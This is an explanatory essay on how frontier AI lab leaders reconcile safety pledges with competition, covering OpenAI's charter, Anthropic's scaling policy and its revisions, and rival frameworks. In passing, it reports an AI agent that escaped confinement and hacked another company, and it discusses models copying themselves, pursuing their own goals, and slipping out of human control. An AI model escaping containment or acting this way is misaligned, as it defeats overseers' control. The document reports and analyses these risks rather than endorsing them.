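# How the leaders of frontier AI companies reconcile calls for safety with competition

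## What lab leaders say they want, and why they say they must be ahead

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Five matter most here. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude. He left OpenAI partly because he thought it was neglecting safety, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026). Elon Musk runs xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta. Demis Hassabis ran Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, until August 2026. He then became chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Hassabis made his main statements about slowing down while he still ran the lab.

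Several of these leaders say they would welcome a coordinated slowdown, meaning an agreement under which all the leading developers, or their governments, limit the pace of AI development together. Yet they keep building, because they say the responsible party should stay ahead until there is such an agreement. This is the second-best argument, that a careful developer should lead the race when the best option, a joint slowdown, is out of reach.

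### Four outcomes, ranked

Suppose that one developer ("we") faces its rivals ("they"), and that each side can either slow down or race. There are four possible outcomes, and the second-best argument puts them in this order:

| Rank | We | They | Short name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | slow | slow | all slow |
| Second | race | slow | only we race |
| Third | race | race | all race |
| Worst | slow | race | only we slow |

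The order of the top two rows determines whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the textbook model of failed cooperation, each side likes "only we race" best. It therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and a promise to slow down is not credible without enforcement. In an assurance game, each side likes "all slow" best, so it prefers to slow down if it expects the other to, and to race otherwise. Transformer's January 2026 newsletter column *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* described the leaders as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. If they mean what they say, they are in an assurance game, and the race is easier to stop.

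The assurance a company needs before slowing down depends partly on how bad it would be to be left behind. Give the four outcomes the values a, b, c and d, from best to worst, and let p be the probability that the others slow down. Slowing is then worth pa + (1 − p)d to the company, and racing is worth pb + (1 − p)c. Slowing is the better choice when p is greater than (c − d) / ((a − b) + (c − d)). If the values are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is one half. If being left behind is a disaster, and d is −7 instead of 1, the threshold rises to nine tenths. So two people can rank the outcomes the same way and still need very different levels of assurance. In effect, leaders are discussing d when they talk about the danger of a Chinese lead and p when they talk about verification.

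Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, contains the plainest corporate statement of the ranking. The company wrote that if developers had reliable ways to check on one another, it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause, provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That puts "all slow" above "only we race", though as an expectation about its own conduct rather than a promise. But Anthropic also warned that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever kept going during a pause could inherit the lead. It added that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic thus claims assurance-game preferences for itself but fears that someone else has prisoner's-dilemma preferences.

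### Who holds the ranking

The clearest spoken statements came at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace than he was predicting might be good, so that society could get the transition right. Amodei said he would prefer that too, and that it "would be better for the world". In a separate session, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause in work on bigger models, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied. In a longer excerpt of his answer in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), he said he had always dreamed that developers would collaborate scientifically as they approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain.

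Chang's question stipulated that everyone else would join. Hassabis's answer therefore shows that he prefers a collective slowdown to continued racing, but not what he would do if one large developer stayed out. Transformer reported that he said such a pause would need international collaboration, and that Amodei said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Six months later, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed an American standards organisation that might supply some of the enforcement. It would be funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government, and it would test the most capable models before release. Labs would take part voluntarily at first. If the danger became serious enough, the organisation could coordinate a slowdown among them.

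Amodei's position has moved. In early 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled the industry with a strong, cheap model, he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that the objection that China will jump ahead if America slows itself down was "absolutely correct". He said the arguments that AI endangers civilisation worried him but were nowhere near good enough to make two rival superpowers hold back. He told people who wanted a pause to produce the evidence first. At Davos a year later, he said he would prefer a slower pace, and in September 2026 he proposed slowing the frontier. That November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", though he now wanted development slow enough to steer safely. His preferred outcome, then, is for everyone to keep competing at a slower pace. Hassabis accepted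 a full pause as a hypothetical, and Anthropic's June essay left room for a temporary one. "Slow" in the table covers all of these positions, although they are quite different policies.

The evidence on Altman from before September 2026 is thinner. In 2015 he called superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, according to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. In July 2026, according to Semafor, he told a podcast about a rogue AI agent that had escaped confinement and hacked another AI company. He called it "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally" and said OpenAI had stopped training the model. That month OpenAI and Anthropic both backed a petition in which 1,224 AI workers asked for regulation to "pace the frontier" and buy time to deal with emerging risks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*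 (2026) reported that Altman also wanted an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, using access to markets and frontier models as leverage. All of this is consistent with putting "all slow" first, but it includes no statement that OpenAI would slow down if the others did.

Musk's position is even less clear. Axios listed him among those who publicly praised Hassabis's framework in July 2026, a surprise given their long rivalry. Yank-Jacobs (2026) writes in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom* that Musk, Altman and Amodei called for pacing in September. Praise for a rival's plan is weak evidence of how someone ranks the four outcomes, especially when the plan begins with voluntary testing.

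Zuckerberg does not share this ranking. In *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), he wrote that a free society should aim to empower people as much as possible, and promised that Meta would build the infrastructure to do it. He returned to the theme in a *Wall Street Journal* article, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (28 July 2026), and in a much longer essay that August, *The Future is for Everyone*. In the essay, he made "balance of power" the foundation of safety. He said he did not understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs, and much of humanity's relevance, "would rush to build that future". This is a fair objection to the second-best argument, whose proponents do have to explain why they are rushing. He proposes putting superintelligence in everybody's hands and letting competing interests check one another. On this view, a joint slowdown among a few labs is dangerous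 because it leaves the technology with a few institutions.

Like the others, Zuckerberg is concerned about China. According to Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, Zuckerberg considers falling behind China by far the greatest risk, and regards a precaution that delays American releases by even a month as a safety hazard in itself. For him, being ahead of China is the goal, while for Amodei it is, at least officially, a fallback. Zuckerberg does not speak for everyone at Meta, as Dawn Song, its vice president of AI research, signed the July petition.

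### From the ranking to "we must lead"

Someone could accept the ranking and still stay out of the industry. To conclude that their own company should be ahead, a leader needs four more premises: someone will build the technology anyway, their company would build it more safely, it can use a lead to work on safety, and rivals would not hold back if it did. Amodei has defended all four, which is one reason he features so heavily in accounts of the argument.

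Speaking to ChinaTalk about the claim that someone will build the technology anyway, he said the United States and China would race by default because its economic and military value was so great and neither side had strong evidence of danger. In June 2026, Anthropic applied the same reasoning to companies, writing that a single lab could pause immediately but that the main effect would be to change who the front-runner is. The premise concerns only one developer dropping out, so it does not follow that the technology would arrive just as soon if several did.

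The claim to build more safely is partly about character and partly about method. Amodei holds that the size of the risk depends on what safeguards developers install, how carefully they train a model, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so a company that chooses well can leave the world safer than if it had never existed. His most concrete comparison was with DeepSeek. He told ChinaTalk that when Anthropic tested whether models would give out hard-to-find information about biological weapons, DeepSeek's model did worse than basically any other the company had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He added that he did not think the models of the day were literally dangerous in this way. The result is some evidence against one Chinese developer on one hazard, but it gives no reason to prefer Anthropic to Google or OpenAI.

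Amodei told ChinaTalk that if America were two years ahead of China, it might use six months of that lead to make sure its own systems were safe and still come out ahead. If the two countries were level, he said, America would have no time to spare, and would have to worry both that China's systems were unsafe and that China would dominate it. He thought two years was the largest lead anyone could achieve, and conceded that the whole plan might prove futile.

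He said there were two ways to get such a margin, accelerating or holding the other side back. Accelerating leaves less time for care, so he favoured holding China back by restricting its supply of chips. In the table's terms, he wanted to get close to "only we race" by slowing the rival without its consent, and then to give up part of the advantage voluntarily. Governments can observe the chip restrictions, but nothing in the plan compels whoever holds the lead to give up six months of it.

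Amodei described relations between America and China as "Hobbesian international anarchy", with no authority above them to enforce a bargain. He understood that American officials had tried to talk to China about AI safety and found little interest, though he had not been in the room. He was sceptical of cooperation but wanted to try it, and guessed that treaties or shared goals might make things 10% safer. He thought a truly convincing demonstration of danger could make cooperation more likely. He also wanted America to negotiate an eventual international regime from a position of strength. In his thinking, a lead is meant both to protect against the failure of cooperation and to improve the terms on which it happens.

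### Ahead of whom?

"Ahead" can mean that the United States is ahead of China, or that one company is ahead of its American rivals. Leaders often switch between these meanings, but their premises don't support both claims equally well.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that Western companies can coordinate because a legislature can bring them all under the same law, so each can know that the others must follow the same safety practices. He said nothing similar exists between the United States and China. At Davos in 2026, he said that if America stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out", according to SmarterX, a company that writes about AI in business.

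If he is right, fear of China gives an American company no reason to try to get ahead of another American company. The country's lead over China is the same whichever of them is in front, unless the competition between them widens it. A lab that wants to lead within the United States has to argue separately that it is safer than its American competitors, or that its leadership changes how they behave. The premise about reciprocity is also much weaker among American companies, since a law could require the restraint that no company trusts the others to show.

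Hassabis treats the two contests as linked, describing developers as "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race". In a June conversation at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top labs. A ban on chip sales would not directly address that worry, but his standards body would, because under his plan every frontier model would eventually have to pass its tests before deployment in the American market. A Chinese developer that did not want American customers could ignore the tests.

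### What makes a lead grow or shrink

How long either kind of lead lasts depends on how easily a rival can copy the leader and how much computing power the rival has.

The cheapest way to copy a stronger model is distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Amodei told ChinaTalk that distilled models tend to be recognizable by their similar mannerisms, and he hoped someone would develop a proper statistical test for this. Some companies hide their models' step-by-step reasoning because it is good training material for copiers. Opinions on distillation follow commercial interests. The leading labs prohibit it in their terms of service, while Zuckerberg wants the law to protect it, which Platformer points out would let Meta build on its rivals' work.

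Theft of model weights is more serious. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it. Some developers, including DeepSeek, publish theirs. Amodei thought that keeping the most powerful weights from a determined state for two years would be "quite challenging", and would require both American counterintelligence and AI systems good enough at security to help defend themselves. He thought a thief could run a stolen model without much difficulty but would find it substantially harder to develop the next one from it. Distillation and theft are both forms of leakage, in which a leader's advances reach its rivals. Leakage also happens when researchers change jobs or publish.

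Export controls instead limit the rival's computing power by restricting sales of technology abroad, here mainly advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Some chips have always got through. The 2022 rules capped a combination of a chip's computing power and the speed at which it communicates with other chips, so the H800, a version with slower communication, could be sold to China legally until new rules in 2023. Amodei put DeepSeek's stock at about 50,000 chips of various kinds, relying on outside estimates that the company had not confirmed. He never expected the controls to prevent purchases on that scale, but he told ChinaTalk that they might prevent the acquisition of a million chips, which would cost tens of billions of dollars and be much harder to smuggle. He thought China would probably make competitive chips of its own in 10 to 15 years, too late for what he saw as the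 critical period, which would end by 2030 at the latest.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI that then helps build its own successor, could upset all these estimates. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it had not reached the full version, in which a system designs its successor without human help. But Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company cautioned that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, and that humans were still better at choosing which problems to work on.

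If the loop closes, Anthropic expects the pace of progress to depend on computing power and how efficiently developers use it. A small lead might then compound into a large one, which makes being ahead look more valuable and being left behind look worse. In the earlier formula, d falls, and a developer needs more assurance before it will slow down. Yet the same process also makes a slowdown attractive, because Anthropic fears that small flaws in today's models could grow as those models build their successors, until people lose control of the models.

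### The race to the top

Anthropic's separate argument for leading its domestic rivals is that a successful, careful company pushes others to adopt better safety practices. Amodei calls this the race to the top, and in November 2026 he explained how it works. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and detailed public accounts of risk help society oversee the whole industry. Amodei also uses hiring to put pressure on rivals. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In 2025 he had told ChinaTalk that one visibly responsible company also makes the others look bad, which gives regulators a reason to go after them.

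Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean influencing competitors. He is firm that it does not mean rushing to finish a safe system before somebody else finishes a dangerous one. He says a company that is behind can still have this influence, though less of it.

Amodei then acknowledged "a real tension here". The race to the top works better from the front, he wrote, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." A leading lab shows its rivals what is possible and gives them something to chase. So the lead that lets Anthropic pull others towards safer practice also shortens the time everyone has to make AI safe. Whether the strategy is a good one depends on which effect is larger, and Amodei did not estimate either. He judged that Anthropic has made many mistakes but has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and that its record justifies the strategy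 overall. His evidence about recruits is his own observation, and his company benefits if people believe it.

Commercial pressure makes the judgement harder to take on trust. In February 2026, Amodei was already talking about the difficulty of balancing safety against that pressure, in a podcast interview that Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. The strategy also depends on the belief that AI can be built safely at all. Amodei wrote in November that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". He said this in a parenthesis, without specifying a test for the belief or an outsider who would apply one.

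## Two written promises to stop: OpenAI's charter and Anthropic's scaling policy

OpenAI and Anthropic have made more definite promises to stop than the one Amodei made in parentheses. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing if a careful rival was about to win the race. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became dangerous before its safeguards were ready, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

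### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of development might become a race with no time for safety. It also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build AGI that benefited everyone.

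A typical trigger for OpenAI's promise would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". That is a forecast, and people who study the same models make very different ones. The rival must also be ahead of OpenAI, have the right values and take enough care, but OpenAI did not define the right values or enough care. Nor did it name anyone to judge whether a rival met the conditions. It said it would work out the specifics in case-by-case agreements, so OpenAI would decide whether a competitor deserved its help, and the competitor would have to accept the terms. OpenAI did not promise to explain its decision if it concluded that nobody qualified.

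The clause follows from the second-best argument more closely than most of what lab leaders have said since. If the aim is for a responsible developer to lead, it should not matter which one does, and two responsible developers have no reason to race each other. A reckless rival would not trigger the clause, so OpenAI would keep racing in the only case where the argument justifies racing. The charter also contains the rest of the argument, that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal effectively with AGI's impact on society because advocacy alone would be insufficient.

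OpenAI was still citing the clause in 2023, when *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented it, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left the clause out. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. The news site index.vn called the new position on competition a 180-degree shift in *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. It said the principles implied that OpenAI would put staying competitive first if it had to, though OpenAI did not say so outright. The German technology site heise observed in *OpenAI redefines its mission* that the emphasis had moved towards prosperity and who shares in it.

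Altman had written on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things". The only solution he saw was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. This could be a principled reason to abandon the clause, which would have committed OpenAI's staff and computers to helping whichever careful project was already ahead. But Euronews suggested that the remark may help explain why OpenAI now talks less about AGI, and a company that wants to win also has a simpler reason to drop the clause, since it promises help to a competitor.

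The charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. At least one commentator thinks OpenAI should act on the clause and surrender the race to Anthropic. According to the aggregator FeedBagel's summary, *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors*, the commentator argues that Anthropic's safety-focused culture and training methods make it the kind of project the charter describes. Even someone who agrees about Anthropic's culture would have to show that Anthropic is closer to AGI than OpenAI and more likely than not to get there within two years, and OpenAI could dispute either point indefinitely.

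### How Anthropic's 2023 policy worked

Anthropic's promise concerned its own models, so nobody had to assess a rival's values or prospects. The company published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The research organisation GovAI outlines the core of the mechanism in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and Anthropic's later notes on the policy fill in the testing:

1. Anthropic defined levels of dangerous capability in advance, such as being able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon.
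2. For each level, it set out the safeguards that would keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs.
3. It tested its models every three months. The tests were supposed to leave a margin, so that a model that passed would still be some way short of the dangerous level even after a sixfold increase in scale.
4. If it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

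The safeguards required substantial engineering. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described its plans for ASL-3, the level it was preparing for. Automatic classifiers would screen users' requests and the model's answers in real time, and slower systems would look for abuse afterwards. Employees would need a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval to access the model weights, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders. The threat of a pause gave everyone at the company a reason to finish this work, because the next model depended on it. Anthropic still counts this "forcing function" among the policy's successes.

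Anthropic admitted to some lapses in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, ran some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and did not design the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. They were mostly procedural, and the report of a three-day delay suggests that the company was at least tracking its compliance.

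Anthropic kept the promise to pause through its next three revisions but changed many of the rules around it. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval between tests to six months, explaining that the shorter one had favoured frequent testing over thorough testing. It also dropped advance board approval of the tests. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own had automatically triggered stronger safeguards, but would now prompt only more testing and faster preparation of those safeguards. The revision also removed protection against distillation from the ASL-2 security standard, because models at that level were not yet dangerous enough to need it. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it had built models at the level below. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to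 withstand.

Anthropic gave reasons for these changes, and some are persuasive. But together the changes made a pause less likely, and the company could make all of them without rewording its promise to pause.

By early 2026, Anthropic was having particular trouble with its threshold for models that could do AI research. On 10 February, it announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold. The company added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like, and it replaced its scaling policy two weeks later.

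Crossing that threshold would not in itself have forced a pause, though the timing looks bad. The old policy required Anthropic to write a case identifying the most immediate risks from models pursuing their own goals and explaining how it had mitigated them. Anthropic had just voluntarily published such a report for Opus 4.6. The trouble with the threshold is better evidence that the old triggers were becoming hard to operate than that Anthropic was about to have to stop.

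### What replaced the pause

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its scaling policy on 24 February 2026, it said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It has revised the text four times since, and the current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. That version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the company's earlier promise as one to make the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did.

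Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take whatever happens from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two lists differ most for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic plans to pursue unconventional security research, and to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats from people and AI systems. It also plans to examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies and to publish reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. For the industry, it recommends a strong argument that neither using the model nor stealing its weights will make any user, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It says this would probably require security near the fourth level on a scale devised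 by the research organisation RAND, along with controls that even the company's chief executive could not get around.

The first list consists of tasks, and the second sets a standard of safety. A company could finish every task and still fall short of the standard. Anthropic could then carry on under the current policy, whereas it had promised to wait under the old one.

Some of Anthropic's commitments remain unconditional. It says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

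The goals have had some effect. By April, Anthropic had launched the security research projects it had planned. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reported meeting another goal on 6 October, almost three months early, when it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such weaknesses. But Anthropic sets goals that it considers achievable, and it grades the results itself. If it misses one, it faces some embarrassment, whereas under the 2023 policy it would have had to hold back a model if a required safeguard was missing.

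### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic retained two promises to delay, but both now depend on its competitors. They apply once the company has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

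The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay until it does. If a single competitor has a better safeguard at comparable cost, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to copy it, but will not necessarily delay to do so.

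This is very close to the second-best argument as company policy. Anthropic slows down when it is far enough ahead, and when everyone else is being careful. In the plan Amodei gave ChinaTalk, America would use some of its lead for safety, but nothing compelled the leader to do so. The clause about a clear lead partly fills that gap, because one company promises to use its own lead this way.

Anthropic has made no promise to delay when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, which is the situation lab leaders usually say they are in. But if it thinks AI is imposing a high risk on the world, and it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals would impose the risk anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and report what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the Risk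 Report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help choose its directors. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide.

The standard of proof matters as much as the scenarios. Anthropic wants clear or strong evidence about its rivals, but concedes that it will often have too little information to tell whether a scenario applies. So neither promise to delay takes effect when the evidence is unclear.

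### Was Anthropic right to change it?

Anthropic's justification is that the world's risk depends on every developer. If one paused to build safeguards while others went ahead without any, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. In November 2026, Amodei gave related reasons for opposing a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. Anthropic does not include the commercial pressure he had discussed in February among the policy's reasons.

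This justification is stronger the longer a pause would last. Anthropic had promised to wait for particular safeguards, not to leave the field. If those safeguards took another two months, the company would lose some sales and perhaps its place at the front, but little of its ability to do research. If they had to keep out the best-funded spies in the world, the pause might never end, and Anthropic would be right to fear irrelevance. It could have promised to pause for a limited time and then reconsider, which would have met much of its own objection, but it dropped the unilateral promise altogether.

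The problem was also an old one. OpenAI had written in 2018 about a race without time for precautions, and Anthropic already had competitors when it made its promise in 2023. A promise to act whatever rivals do is valuable when acting would hurt the company's business, so critics can reasonably object that Anthropic gave it up just as it might have started to matter. The organisers of a November 2026 statement calling the company unsafe cited this decision. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a weaker promise the company will keep is better than a stronger one nobody expects it to keep, and that Anthropic now at least admits what it would do under pressure.

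Anthropic's own theory of a race to the top holds that its example influences rivals. If so, a pause might influence them too, and an account of the drawbacks of pausing alone should include that benefit. There is evidence that its example has mattered. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies by December 2025, including Meta and xAI, and GovAI writes that such policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Governments helped, since sixteen companies had agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish policies. But publishing a policy demands much less of a company than pausing, so the spread of these policies is weak evidence that rivals would copy a pause.

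Anthropic also says it can still pause whenever it likes. It made this explicit in April 2026, after readers asked for clearer language, and it now writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where its promises do not apply. This makes clear that the new policy does not forbid a pause, but it is little help in knowing in advance whether Anthropic will pause, which was the purpose of the 2023 promise.

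### A trigger that is hard to see

Both of Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on recognising when AI has begun to automate AI research. The company has found this hard to define, and revised the definition in April and July 2026.

Models meet the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of progress doubles and AI has plausibly helped to cause the doubling. Suppose that in a normal year developers train with three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, they would make two years of progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because progress would not necessarily double as a result. For the second test, the pace must also exceed the fastest extended progress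 that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, and look likely to accelerate further.

Under Anthropic's July revision, the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress decline, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic chose this rule because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The decision is defensible, but it also means that researchers could come to depend heavily on AI without the threshold being met.

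Outsiders have begun to check Anthropic's measurements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined a private version of the company's August 2026 Risk Report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to Nicholas Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. When the result is this close to two, small choices about method determine whether the promises apply.

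Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the previous day, Anthropic had said that this model had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other a trend. He also notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from passing on some of the forecasts, so outsiders cannot see the full basis for the conclusion.

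Acting on a forecast makes sense because measurements of progress arrive after the research that produced it. Anthropic admitted in the same prospectus that it had previously missed a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Such delays are a serious problem for any promise to stop when a model reaches a given capability, including the 2023 version.

The announcement does not settle whether Anthropic now has to delay anything. One of Anthropic's promises applies only if no competitor is close behind, and another only if all competitors have strong safeguards. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". At the end of November, Amodei postponed the start of training for the next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). He described the delay as voluntary.

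The policy may change again. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) that Anthropic had told investors it was considering revising the policy to keep humans in control of frontier development. The company said it did not plan to let Claude design new frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that became technically possible. Version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

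### What rivals' behaviour changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made its safeguards depend on competitors ten months before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework, the document in which it commits to safeguards for dangerous models. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must first confirm rigorously that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective.

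Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Under the clause, one careless release could lower standards across the industry. The conditions would limit the damage if an outsider enforced them, but The Decoder reported that OpenAI's management makes the final decision and an internal Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. In 2026, when OpenAI published a separate document on how it complies with new laws, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

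Google DeepMind has been vaguer. The 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended some safeguards to the whole industry, on the grounds that they do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. Google's own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols. The current version, 3.1, from April 2026, adds a section on governance. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the update an improvement overall but the governance section thin, saying that decisions still rest on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

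| Promise or clause | What sets it off | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | A careful rival is likely to build AGI first, typically within two years | OpenAI stops competing and helps | OpenAI, with no named judge |
| Anthropic's first policy (2023) | Its own model nears a dangerous level without the required safeguards | Anthropic pauses | Anthropic, with its board approving the tests in advance |
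| Anthropic's current policy (2026) | It has a clear lead, or all close competitors are careful | Anthropic delays until its safeguards are strong enough | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its requirements | OpenAI's management |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025 text) | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Google may not adopt its own | Google DeepMind |

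OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to have evidence about a rival before it can loosen its safeguards, whereas Anthropic's current policy requires evidence about rivals before the company has any duty to delay. Companies rarely know much about what their competitors are building, so OpenAI's wording usually favours keeping the safeguards and Anthropic's favours continuing without delay. OpenAI's is the better design in this respect, although Anthropic gives outsiders more information with which to judge what it does.

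Neither company has made its promises hard to withdraw. OpenAI left the charter clause out of its new principles, and the charter has no procedure for amendments. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which cannot veto them. The company has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it could end a promise without advance notice. It commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its own procedures.

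Anthropic's employees may be a stronger constraint. At least 200 of them see each Risk Report without redactions, and the company has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Anyone who joined because of the 2023 promise was free to object when Anthropic dropped it. The change brought the company lasting criticism, but it was still able to file to sell shares eight months later.

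## What the companies asked of the US government in formal submissions

A company can write its own safety policy, but a slowdown that included China would need governments. The leading labs had a chance to ask for one in early 2025, when the new Trump administration was drafting its AI Action Plan, a statement of its priorities for the technology, and invited public comments. It received more than 10,000 comments, according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025). Anthropic sent its comments on 6 March, and OpenAI and Google sent theirs on 13 March. All three companies supported American leadership, and none asked for a slowdown or any kind of coordination with China, but they differed on most other subjects.

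| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | A rival that American AI must beat | An adversary over which America should stay dominant | Comes up only as a source of patents |
| Export controls | Shut China out, loosen limits for friendly countries | Tighten them | "Balanced" controls that burden cloud companies less |
| Testing of models | Voluntary, with legal protection for companies that take part | Build up government testing, and require it if the evidence justifies that | Voluntary, with other countries accepting the home government's results |
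| State laws | Federal override for companies that take part in testing | No position | Federal override for frontier models |
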